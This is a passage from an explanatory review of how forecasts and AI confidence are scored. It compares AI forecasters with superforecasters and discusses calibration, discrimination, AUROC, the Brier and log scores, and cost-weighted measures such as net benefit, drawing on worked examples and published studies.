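Nel concludes that four of the five models did worse than uninformed guessing and that extended reasoning made calibration worse. The last column gives reason to doubt both conclusions. The prompt asked each model to answer yes or no, then give its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave 50% or more on 299 of 300 questions. If those numbers were its probabilities of "yes", it should have answered "yes" almost every time and been right about 40% of the time, but it was right 65% of the time. It probably often answered "no" and then gave its confidence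 in that "no". A confident, correct "no" would then be scored as a confident, wrong "yes". If all of its numbers were confidence in its own answers, Nel's averages imply a Brier score of about 0.25, close to the base-rate forecaster's. DeepSeek and Kimi show a milder form of the same pattern.

Claude's positive skill score of 0.057 on this set also doesn't establish that it could tell likely events from unlikely ones within a category. The share of "yes" answers varied by category, with 12.5% for financial questions and 60% for questions about companies. Someone who gave every question its category's share as the forecast would have scored about 0.224, slightly better than Claude. That result is partly hindsight, since nobody knew those shares in advance and several categories have fewer than ten questions.

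### AI forecasters against the best humans

Systems that can search for news and combine several models have since done much better. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half the questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the other half from data series such as stock prices.

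The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. The institute warned that the evidence fits parity better than AI superiority.

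It also warned that its human forecasts date from 2024. According to Dominus, 39 superforecasters took part once, in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions and 521 of their data questions had resolved by August 2026. The AI entries answered different questions, including up to 3,076 from markets. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, objected in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, though they normally work in teams and revise often. The institute planned a new human round for fall 2026.

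The leaderboard also shows that a score's level can mislead. It reports a Brier Index, which ranges from 50 for someone who always says 50% to 100 for a perfect record. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines the index as 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. The questions in the pool had become harder, and the institute uses the pool's average difficulty to convert adjusted scores into the index.

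Because of the square root, the index on a single question is just the absolute error reversed so that higher is better, and the absolute error is not a proper score. In answer to a reader, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that the transformation may not preserve propriety, but said that this does not affect the ranking.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Its FutureEval tournament pits ten professional forecasters, the Pros, against a team of the ten best bots. For a question that resolves "yes", the head-to-head score is

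$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bots' probability}}{\text{Pros' probability}}$$

so a negative number means that the Pros did better. This is the difference between two log scores, multiplied by 100.

In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.0, meaning they typically gave what happened a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports a spring 2026 score of −1.25, which Metaculus based on 99 shared questions (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37, one-sided p = 0.247). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26 (two-sided p = 0.935). The improvement from spring to summer was not significant either (p = 0.784). Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

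The results of both tournaments therefore suggest that the best AI systems and the best human forecasters are now too close for the average score to separate them, at least on the questions used.

### Models that see the market price

A high average on ForecastBench does not show where the accuracy came from. The institute gives systems on the main leaderboard the current market price for each market question. Good Judgment points to an earlier finding that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given, and argues that nobody has checked whether the top systems do more than copy those prices.

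Dominus tested this by comparing every entry with the market. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had received. None did significantly better after correction for multiple tests. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close (p = 0.004 and 0.017 before correction), and the superforecasters had seen the price too. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9 on the index, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. The institute's own simpler models typically scored 68.1 with the price. Without it, they typically scored 51.5, barely above the 50 for always forecasting 50%.

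*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reports a similar result for general-purpose models across 25 rounds and finds that superforecasters add much more information.

The mean score is still valid when a model copies market prices, because a copied price can be an accurate probability. That is enough for someone who only wants an accurate probability, but the copying matters to anyone who wants to use the same model on a question that no market has priced.

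### The dispute over extreme losses

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, and his co-authors object to forecasting tournaments on other grounds. *False Dichotomy Alert*, a 2022 reply by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, reports their objection that tournaments of yes-or-no questions cannot stand in for a survival function, which gives the probability that a loss exceeds each possible size. The difference between the two is greatest for fat-tailed losses, where a few extreme cases account for much of the total harm.

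Suppose two kinds of disaster each have a 1% chance of costing more than $1 billion. Losses above that line average $1.5 billion for the first kind and $11 billion for the second, which has a much fatter tail. Power-law distributions can produce either average. A forecaster who says 1% for each is right in both cases and has the same expected Brier score, 0.0099, although the second kind does more than seven times as much damage on average when losses exceed $1 billion.

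Tetlock and colleagues reply that their tournaments were never meant to test forecasts of rare, extreme events. US intelligence agencies sponsored the research program to improve analysts' answers to questions that would be settled soon. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the program's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, including a prediction market for analysts with access to classified information.

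They also argue that the two programs depend on each other. A forecaster's skill determines how many false alarms come with each level of warning, and policymakers then choose the level. In their rough illustration, superforecasters who catch half of all events raise false alarms on 16% of non-events, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. Taleb's side wants society to accept more false alarms where ruin is possible, but concedes that some claims of risk are frivolous. Separating those from serious claims requires at least an implicit judgment of probability.

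That is a good answer to the claim that probability scores are useless for policy. But yes-or-no scores still don't measure the size of losses, and Tetlock and colleagues don't claim that they do. They accept that tail risks call for forecasts of whole distributions and for scores that punish misses at tiny probabilities much more severely, such as the log score. They also concede that the benefits of their methods should shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly. The tournaments offer little evidence on this, because their organizers chose questions about events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance of happening.

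### Rare questions within a fair ranking

A mean score can rank forecasters fairly on a mixed set of questions and still reveal almost nothing about their performance on the rare questions in it. Dominus reports that half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%. If a forecaster said 0.1% instead of 1% on that half, and 1% was right, the average Brier score would worsen by about 0.00004. The gap between Cassi's score and the superforecasters' score on market questions is more than a hundred times as large.

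The log score is harsher, but a tournament may contain too few rare events for that to matter. Suppose ten of 99 questions each have a 2% chance of "yes". One team forecasts 2% on all ten, another forecasts 0.2%, and they agree on everything else. There is an 82% chance that none of the ten events happens, in which case the team that said 0.2% finishes ahead by 0.18 points per question, close to the entire gap between bots and Pros in the summer. If one event does happen, that team finishes more than two points per question behind. Forecasting 2% still gives the better expected score, but a team that only cares about finishing first would do better to forecast 0.2%.

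EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI forecasters at least as good as top humans on traditional questions, and says researchers now need to learn how that success declines on other kinds of questions.

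## The case for reporting calibration and discrimination separately

A proper score can rank forecasters correctly without showing why one of them did better, so some evaluators want to publish measures of calibration and discrimination alongside it. They value calibration because events given a 10% chance should happen about 10% of the time, but they don't treat it as evidence of skill. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains why both matter for a model's confidence in its own answers. Users misread confidence that is badly calibrated, and confidence that is the same for right and wrong answers doesn't help them tell which are right. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, warns that presenting calibration as enough for good decisions may focus attention on the wrong thing, especially when the predictions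 go to human experts.

### Two calibrated rain forecasters

Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days. Another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated over any even number of days, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25.

Foster and Hart divide forecasting into two tasks, sorting days into groups and putting the right number on each group. If an event happens on every odd day and never on even days, a forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days sorts perfectly but uses the wrong numbers. Their calibration error, measured by the reliability term, is 0.0625, so on calibration alone they would rank below someone who says 50% every day, whose error is 0. Yet anyone who looked at the record could make the first forecaster's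 predictions perfect by replacing 75% with 100% and 25% with 0%.

Good calibration alone also doesn't demonstrate expertise. In 1998, Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can guarantee long-run calibration, whatever the weather does, by following a partly random procedure that requires no knowledge of meteorology. Foster and Hart still consider calibration useful but conclude that experts should be tested by the Brier score, not by calibration alone.

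Foster and Hart showed that calibration errors can be repaired as the forecasts come in, by replacing each forecast with the event's frequency on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number. In the long run, this improves the Brier score by at least the calibration error. Poor discrimination has no such mechanical fix, so it helps to report the two separately and show which problem a forecaster has.

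Correcting the forecasts is slow when events are rare. If events make up 1% of a group, there is about a 60% chance that none occurs in the first 50 cases, in which case the corrected forecast would be zero.

### The conclave

Paleka and colleagues, crediting a 2023 essay by Eigil Rischel, point out that when events are rare, forecasting the base rate can give better calibration than trying to tell the cases apart. In their example, one of 100 cardinals will become pope, and forecasters answer a yes-or-no question about each. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to each of the other 95. One of the front-runners wins.

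The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since 1% of the cardinals became pope. For the second, the event happened in one of five cases given 10%, or 20%, and in none of the cases given 0.5%. The reliability term is

$$0.05\,(0.10-0.20)^2 + 0.95\,(0.005-0)^2 \approx 0.0005$$

and the resolution term is

$$0.05\,(0.20-0.01)^2 + 0.95\,(0-0.01)^2 = 0.0019$$

| | 1% for every cardinal | Five front-runners |
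|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.0019 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The second forecaster has worse calibration but a better Brier score, and is more useful to anyone preparing for the result, provided one of the five front-runners wins. If an outsider wins, the second forecaster scores 0.0104, which is worse than the first forecaster's score. Before the vote, the second forecaster has the better expected score if the chance of a front-runner winning is above 28%.

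Part of the second forecaster's calibration error comes from scoring only one conclave. The share of winners among the five front-runners can only be 0% or 20%, so a forecast of 10% for each will show a 10-point error even if it is correct. The forecaster who says 1% for everyone is certain to get a perfect calibration score, because one cardinal in 100 must win. With so few events, a forecaster can get a worse calibration score simply for assigning different probabilities to different cases.

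Paleka and colleagues recommend computing at least the Brier score, calibration and the log score. None of the three isolates discrimination, so a report that shows both calibration and discrimination also needs AUROC or the resolution term of the Brier score.

### What a single score can hide

Merkle and Hartman compared four forecasting systems on 76 questions from a US intelligence tournament. Two of the systems had almost the same score, 0.353 and 0.349 on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. The first had the best discrimination of the four (0.607) but the worst calibration error (0.198), while the second had the worst discrimination (0.553) but the best calibration error (0.136). Correcting both systems' probabilities in hindsight would lower the first system's score to about 0.16 and the second's to about 0.22. Someone able to recalibrate a system should therefore prefer the first,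 even though its original score was slightly worse.

A score can also improve while discrimination gets worse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B to state better confidence in its answers to mathematical problems. On eight general-reasoning benchmarks, its ECE improved from 0.47 to 0.25 and its Brier score from 0.45 to 0.29. But AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61, so the model became worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Its accuracy barely changed. When they followed the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded good confidence, AUROC ended above its original level for four of the five methods they tried.

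Something similar happens in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* when the questions change. A Claude Opus model scored 0.207 on events that had resolved by the end of 2024, which could have been in its training data. On events that resolved after June 2025, it scored 0.193. It may seem odd that the model did better on events it was less likely to have read about. The decomposition explains the result:

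| | Resolved by end of 2024 | Resolved after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.193 |

The model's resolution was lower on the newer events, as one would expect if it had less information about them. Its overall score on them was still better because it was better calibrated and because the base rate made the newer questions easier.

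### Evidence from small language models

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares three sources of confidence in five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on factual and mathematical questions. For stated confidence, each model chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which the researchers converted into probabilities. For sampling agreement, they drew ten answers to each question and measured how much they agreed. The third source was a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations from before it answered.

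All three signals were available for 842 test questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly:

| | Stated confidence | Probe | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, 15 bins (lower is better) | 0.037 | 0.050 | 0.070 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.032 | 0.052 | 0.064 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.171 | 0.152 | 0.147 |

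Stated confidence had the best ECE and the worst Brier score. Sampling agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence, and this gain far outweighed the difference in calibration. Sampling agreement also took about ten times as much compute.

The low ECE of stated confidence was measured after recalibration. The raw confidence was often extreme. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a label, the models gave 90 or more in 87% of responses. Recalibrating a signal that barely separates right answers from wrong ones pulls every value towards the base rate, so the result resembles a base-rate forecaster. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question type behind the table, recalibrated confidence never exceeded 50%. The low ECE is therefore better evidence that a weak signal can easily get a good ECE than that small models judge themselves well.

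Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found an even larger gap in Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. The model identified the food in 100 photographs, choosing from four options each time. Ferdous compared its stated confidence with the average probability it assigned to each piece of text in its answer. On clean images, the model got 99 of the 100 right, and both measures were mostly between 80% and 100%. Their calibration plots looked the same, but the AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for average probability.

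Those two AUROCs depend on a single wrong answer. An AUROC of 0.92 means that this answer had a lower internal probability than about 91 of the 99 right ones. The reported 95% interval, 0.86 to 0.97, comes from resampling the same 100 answers, so it doesn't show how well the signal would detect a different mistake. Ferdous's tests on degraded images provide better evidence because the model made more errors:

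| | Errors in 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, internal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strong loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe darkness | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The last row shows why AUROC can't replace calibration. In severe darkness, accuracy fell to 22%, but the model's average stated confidence was still 87%. ECE rose to 0.65, yet the AUROC of stated confidence was higher than on clean images. An evaluator looking only at AUROC would miss that the model's confidence was about 65 points too high.

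### Larger models

The arithmetic is the same for models of any size, but the best source of confidence differs. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the stated confidence of two much more capable models had better AUROC and ECE than agreement among ten sampled answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.85 and an ECE of 0.025, compared with 0.75 and 0.090 for sampling agreement. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 0.81 and 0.076, compared with 0.73 and 0.086. Ghosh and colleagues' advice to prefer sampling agreement therefore may not apply beyond small models. Their warning about ECE still applies. *Confidence Comes from Experience* does not highlight the best ECEs in its results, because some calibration methods get close to zero merely by flattening the scores.

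Discrimination also depends on when a model states its confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that on mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, when it gave its confidence before solving the problem, and 0.79 when it did so afterwards.

Some models have the opposite weakness, with useful discrimination but poor calibration. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) reports this pattern in all five non-Opus models it tested. Their confidence could rank answers but was too far off to use as a probability. Adding a calibration step cut the ECE to roughly a tenth of its original value.

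*ConfidenceBench* (2026) shows that two models can have similar calibration and accuracy but different Brier scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Standard both answered about 76% of questions correctly, and their ECEs, 0.069 and 0.067, were too close to tell the models apart. Their Brier scores were 0.103 and 0.117. Since the base rates were nearly equal, the difference probably comes mostly from discrimination.

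Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the same Brier score as Opus, 0.103, but it answered 83% of the questions correctly. A base-rate forecaster would score 0.143 on Gemini's answers and 0.182 on Opus's, which gives skill scores of about 0.28 for Gemini and 0.44 for Opus. Gemini was more accurate, but Opus's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were right.

When a model's confidence poorly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, reducing errors means withholding many correct answers, even if the average error rate is known. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that AUROC is usually between 0.70 and 0.85 when models judge their own answers to factual questions. In its simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 gets 25% of its answers wrong. Cutting that error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers would also discard 52%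 of the correct ones. The share of correct answers discarded drops below 5% only when AUROC reaches about 0.95.

### Estimates from a few events

Splitting a score into parts takes more data than computing it, because the evaluator has to estimate how often the event happens in each bin. If the true frequency in a bin is $q$ and the bin has $n$ cases, chance alone produces an average squared error of

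$$\frac{q(1-q)}{n}$$

in the observed frequency. Squared errors can't cancel out, so even perfect forecasts appear to have some calibration error. Chance differences between bins make resolution look too high as well. Merkle and Hartman cite work on this bias by Ferro and Fricker, who published a corrected decomposition in 2012. The biases cancel when the three terms are added together, so the Brier score itself doesn't have this problem.

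On rare questions, the bias in the reliability term can be larger than a serious calibration error. Suppose a forecaster correctly says 1% on each of 100 questions. Chance alone gives an expected reliability term of 0.000099. A forecaster who says 0.1%, ten times too low, has a true calibration error of only 0.000081. With 10,000 questions, the error from chance falls to about 0.000001, and the underestimate becomes easy to detect.

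ECE also depends on the number of bins. In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison, going from 15 bins to ten lowered the probe's ECE from 0.050 to 0.034 but lowered the ECE of stated confidence only from 0.037 to 0.033, so stated confidence lost almost all of its advantage over the probe.

Binning leaves a gap between the Brier score and the sum of its parts, and that gap matters more on rare questions. *Foresight Arena* (2026) puts 350 predictions from each AI agent into ten bins, which leaves a gap of up to about 0.002. A gap of that size is small for questions with a base rate near 50%, but at a base rate of 1% it would be a fifth of the score of a forecaster who always predicts the base rate.

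*Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) compared two methods of forecasting spikes 24 hours ahead, using a rule fixed in advance to decide whether any improvement came from calibration or resolution. The reliability term improved by 0.0000538 and the resolution term by 0.0000518, so the rule credited calibration. But the difference between them was 0.000002, less than the gaps of 0.00008 and 0.000039 that binning left for the two methods. With different bins, the rule no longer applied. The paper concludes that its test data could not separate the two explanations.

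Readers can at least check whether the published terms roughly add up to the reported Brier score. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) reports a reliability of 0.010, a resolution of 0.003 and an uncertainty of 0.211 for Claude Opus 4.7, which imply a Brier score of about 0.218, but the reported score is 0.102. Ordinary binning error is far too small to explain the difference, so the published terms can't be used as evidence about the model's discrimination.

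### Questions on mixed topics

Mixed topics make it harder to decompose the Brier score because the evaluator has to decide what counts as the event in each question. A tournament might include questions on whether a war will start, whether a president will stay in office and which of four candidates will win an election. Merkle and Hartman shuffle the order of each question's possible answers many times, calculate the decomposition each time and average the results. Shuffling doesn't change the Brier score. They also weight the daily forecasts so that a question open for months counts as much as one open for a week. The method requires all forecasters to answer the same questions at the same times.

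This makes it possible to compare forecasters across topics, but it can hide the rarity of an event. If every question has two possible answers, shuffling pushes the base rate towards 50%, because one of the two always happens. Take the forecaster from the earlier examples who gives each of 10,000 questions a 1% chance when 100 events occur. After shuffling, about half of the forecasts refer to the event and say 1%, while the other half refer to its absence and say 99%. Both are correct on average, so the resolution term is

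$$0.5\,(0.01-0.5)^2 + 0.5\,(0.99-0.5)^2 = 0.2401$$

out of a possible 0.25. A forecaster who can't tell any of the cases apart now seems to have nearly perfect discrimination. The forecaster who concentrated 80 of the events in a group of 200 gets 0.2432, barely more.

Merkle and Hartman describe a way to avoid this, which is to code every question by whether the status quo changes. The status quo is usually clear for questions about disasters, and the base rate stays low. They note that this coding does not work as well for questions about quantities, such as next month's share price, and they did not use it in their own example.

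Another option is to report each topic separately. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) provides data for this, with answers and stated confidence from 33 language models on 1,500 exam questions across many subjects. But each topic has fewer questions and errors than the full set, so its estimates are less certain.

### AUROC and false alarms

AUROC needs no bins and, unlike the resolution term, reflects whether higher forecasts go with the event happening. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that assigns 0% whenever the event happens and 100% whenever it doesn't. Its resolution is the highest possible, because the event always happens in one forecast group and never in the other, but its AUROC is 0.

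However, AUROC needs at least one event and one non-event, and it is unreliable with only a few of either. Ferdous could not calculate it for image conditions in which the model made no mistakes. AUROC is also difficult to compare between models when each model is predicting whether its own answers are correct, because a stronger model may make errors only on the hardest questions, where mistakes are harder to spot. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how well a model detects its errors relative to how well it performs the task.

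AUROC's main limitation for rare events is that it does not depend on the base rate. It compares one event with one non-event at a time, so it stays the same however many harmless cases there are for each dangerous one. A system can therefore have a high AUROC even when most of its alarms are false.

Precision and recall make those false alarms visible. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real events, and recall is the share of real events that get flagged. The forecaster who puts 80 of the 100 events in a group of 200 cases has 40% precision and 80% recall when flagging that group. With ten times as many harmless cases, flagged at the same rate, recall would still be 80% and AUROC 0.89, but precision would fall to about 6%.

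A precision-recall curve shows precision and recall as the evaluator lowers the probability threshold for flagging a case. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, but it usually reduces precision because the system flags more harmless cases. Random flagging has a precision equal to the base rate on average, so for events with a 1% base rate, a useful system's precision must stay well above 1%. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, but this depends on the base rate, so evaluators shouldn't compare it across test sets with different base rates.

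Like AUROC, precision-recall curves depend only on how the predicted probabilities rank the cases, so they don't measure calibration. Halving every probability would leave the curve unchanged, but a user who acts only when the probability exceeds a fixed threshold could miss many more events. The curve also doesn't identify the best threshold. Whether a precision of 40% is acceptable depends on the harm from a missed event and the resources needed to check a false alarm.

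## The case for weighting errors by what they cost

A third group of evaluators judges a forecast by whether it leads to good decisions, so they think the score should reflect how much harm a miss does and how much a false alarm does. In their view, calibration and discrimination matter only to the extent that they change what somebody does.

### The decision threshold

Suppose a false alarm costs $F$ and a miss costs $M$. In a case with probability $p$, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, because the action is wasted if the event doesn't happen. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $pM$. Acting is therefore better when $pM > (1-p)F$, which is the same as

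$$p > c = \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold $c$ is 1%. A hundred cases with a 1% probability contain one event on average. Acting on all of them therefore prevents an average of one miss and produces 99 false alarms, which together do as much harm as the miss would have done.

$M$ is the difference in cost between missing an event and catching it, which is usually less than the full harm of the event. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024), a paper on medical risk models, makes this explicit by starting from four costs, one for each combination of treated or untreated and ill or healthy. Suppose an untreated infection costs $10,000, a treated one costs $2,000, and treating a healthy person wastes $500. Then $M$ is $8,000 and the threshold is 500/8,500, or 5.9%. Using the full $10,000 as $M$ would wrongly lower the threshold to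 4.8%.

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the decision, so we can scale them to add up to 1. A false alarm then costs $c$ and a miss costs $1-c$. At a threshold of 1%, $c$ is 0.01, so a miss costs 0.99. Averaging these costs over all questions gives a score for users with that threshold.

At a threshold of 50%, the two errors count equally, and the score is half the share of wrong decisions. Percentage correct, the measure Finley reported for his tornado forecasts, therefore suits only someone who minds a needless warning as much as a missed tornado. This measure, also called accuracy, is still popular. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. At two of the three, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy.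 Fewer than 15% reported a proper scoring rule.

### The Brier and log scores as averages over thresholds

Proper scores may seem to have nothing to do with costs, but each of them is a weighted average of these threshold losses. Imagine one user at every threshold from 0 to 1, all acting on the same forecast $p$. Users with thresholds below $p$ act, and the others don't. If the event happens, everyone with a threshold above $p$ has missed it, and their losses add up to

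$$\int_p^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2}$$

If it does not happen, everyone with a threshold below $p$ has raised a false alarm, and their losses add up to

$$\int_0^p c\,dc = \frac{p^2}{2}$$

Both results are half the Brier score. The Brier score is therefore twice the average loss over all thresholds, with every threshold weighted equally. (Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of two, which makes no difference to rankings.)

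Equal weighting puts just 5% of the weight on thresholds below 5% and half on thresholds above 50%. A threshold above 50% suits someone who thinks a false alarm is worse than a miss, and few people think that about disasters. When the base rate is 1%, about a quarter of the base-rate forecaster's Brier score comes from thresholds above 50%, and only about 9% comes from thresholds below 5%.

The log score comes from the same calculation with each threshold weighted by $1/(c(1-c))$. If the event happens, the $1-c$ cancels and the total is

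$$\int_p^1 \frac{1}{c}\,dc = -\ln p$$

The log score gives a weight of 4 to a threshold of 50% and 101 to a threshold of 1%. Its total weight is nearly equal across the ranges from 0.1% to 1%, from 1% to 10% and from 10% to 50%. The Brier score gives the 10% to 50% range 44 times as much weight as the 0.1% to 1% range.

A forecaster who says 0.1% when the true chance is 1% affects only users with thresholds between 0.1% and 1%, who should act and don't. Each of these users loses an extra $0.01-c$ on average, where $c$ is the user's threshold. Under the Brier score, these losses add up to very little because the range covers only 0.9% of all thresholds.

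| True chance 1% | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score for saying 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0560 |
| Added by saying 0.1% | 0.000081 (0.8%) | 0.0141 (25%) |
| Added by saying 10% | 0.0081 (82%) | 0.0713 (127%) |

The log score also makes the mistake easier to detect. In the earlier test of 200 questions, the Brier score had about a 40% chance of ranking the 0.1% forecaster first. The log score ranks that forecaster first only if no events occur, which has a 13% chance.

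The log score treats overstatement and understatement more evenly than the Brier score does, but it still doesn't favor erring on the side of caution. In the last row of the table, the Brier score penalizes a tenfold overstatement 100 times as much as a tenfold understatement, and the log score penalizes it five times as much.

### Murphy curves

An evaluator can show the loss at every threshold instead of choosing weights. In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) proposed plotting average loss against the threshold, in a chart they called a Murphy diagram. They credit the underlying mathematics for yes-or-no events to work from 1966 and 1989. Dimitriadis and colleagues double the losses when they draw the curve, which makes its height at a 50% threshold equal to the misclassification rate and the area under it equal to the Brier score.

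Forecaster A from the earlier examples says 1% on all 10,000 questions, while forecaster B says 30% on 200 of them and 0.5% on the rest. Their total losses, at $c$ per false alarm and $1-c$ per miss, are:

| Threshold | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.8% | 79.2 | 20.8 |
| 5% | 95 | 25 |
| 20% | 80 | 40 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |

With either forecaster, the user acts on everything at a threshold of 0.1% and on nothing at 50%. B is better at thresholds between 0.5% and 30% and never worse. Ehm and colleagues prove that a forecaster who is at least as good as another at every threshold is also at least as good under every proper score, so no weighting of errors by cost could put A ahead of B.

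The costs do matter when two loss curves cross. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare day-ahead forecasts of solar flares, which occurred in about 30% of cases. A forecast from Trinity College Dublin had lower losses than one from the Korean Space Weather Agency at thresholds up to about 30%, and higher losses above 50%. The Korean forecast had the better Brier score (0.184 to 0.193, where lower is better), but the Dublin forecast had the better log score, because the Korean one had ruled out an outcome that then occurred and so scored infinity.

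If the forecasts are calibrated, AUROC is also an average over thresholds, but its weights come from the forecasts. It therefore weights misses against false alarms differently for two models tested on the same patients, a dependence on the model that the statistician David Hand called "absurd".

### Net benefit and the Brier score in medicine

The best-known attack on the Brier score from this side comes from medicine. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, compared it with net benefit, which puts the value of a test in terms of cases found:

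$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The last factor converts false alarms into the same units as detected cases. At a threshold of 5%, the factor is 1/19, so 19 needless treatments cancel out one detected case. At any single threshold, net benefit and the threshold loss rank forecasts in the same order.

In their main example, 20% of patients have a condition that is dangerous if missed but easy to treat, such as cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. One test catches 95% of cases but clears only 50% of healthy patients. Another catches 50% of cases and clears 95% of healthy patients. Among 1,000 patients, the sensitive test finds 190 of the 200 cases and raises 400 false alarms. Its net benefit at a threshold of 5% is

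$$0.190 - 0.400 \times \tfrac{1}{19} = 0.169$$

which is worth as much as finding 169 cases with no false alarms. The specific test finds 100 cases with 40 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.098. Yet the specific test has the better Brier score, 0.117 against 0.139, even after Assel and colleagues replace each test result with the correct probability of disease.

The two tests have the same net benefit, 0.090, at a threshold of 20%. The sensitive test is more useful at 5%, and the specific test just above 20%. Because 80% of the Brier score's weight lies above 20%, the score mostly reflects the needs of people outside this clinic.

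The specific test's net benefit of 0.098 assumes that the doctor sends home every patient who tests negative. But those patients still have a 12% chance of disease. A doctor who knew that and had a 5% threshold for treatment would treat everyone, for a net benefit of 0.158. The sensitive test would still be better, but by 0.011 instead of 0.071.

Assel and colleagues also tried three other comparisons:

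- Treating everyone has a Brier score of 0.80 and treating no one has a score of 0.20, if "treat" counts as 100% and "don't treat" as 0%. At a 5% threshold, treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.158 and treating no one has zero.
- A risk model that overstates everyone's risk has a worse Brier score than the specific test (0.171 against 0.117) but a higher net benefit (0.158 against 0.098).
- The same overstating model has a worse Brier score than one that understates risk by an equal amount on the log-odds scale (0.171 against 0.154). At 5%, its net benefit is higher, 0.158 against 0.148.

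In the last comparison, the overstating model beats treating everyone by only 0.0004, so it is hardly worth using at that threshold. The understating model does worse than treating everyone.

Assel and colleagues say they use the Brier score themselves in the early stages of building a model. They object only to using it to decide whether clinics should adopt a test.

### Scores for a range of thresholds

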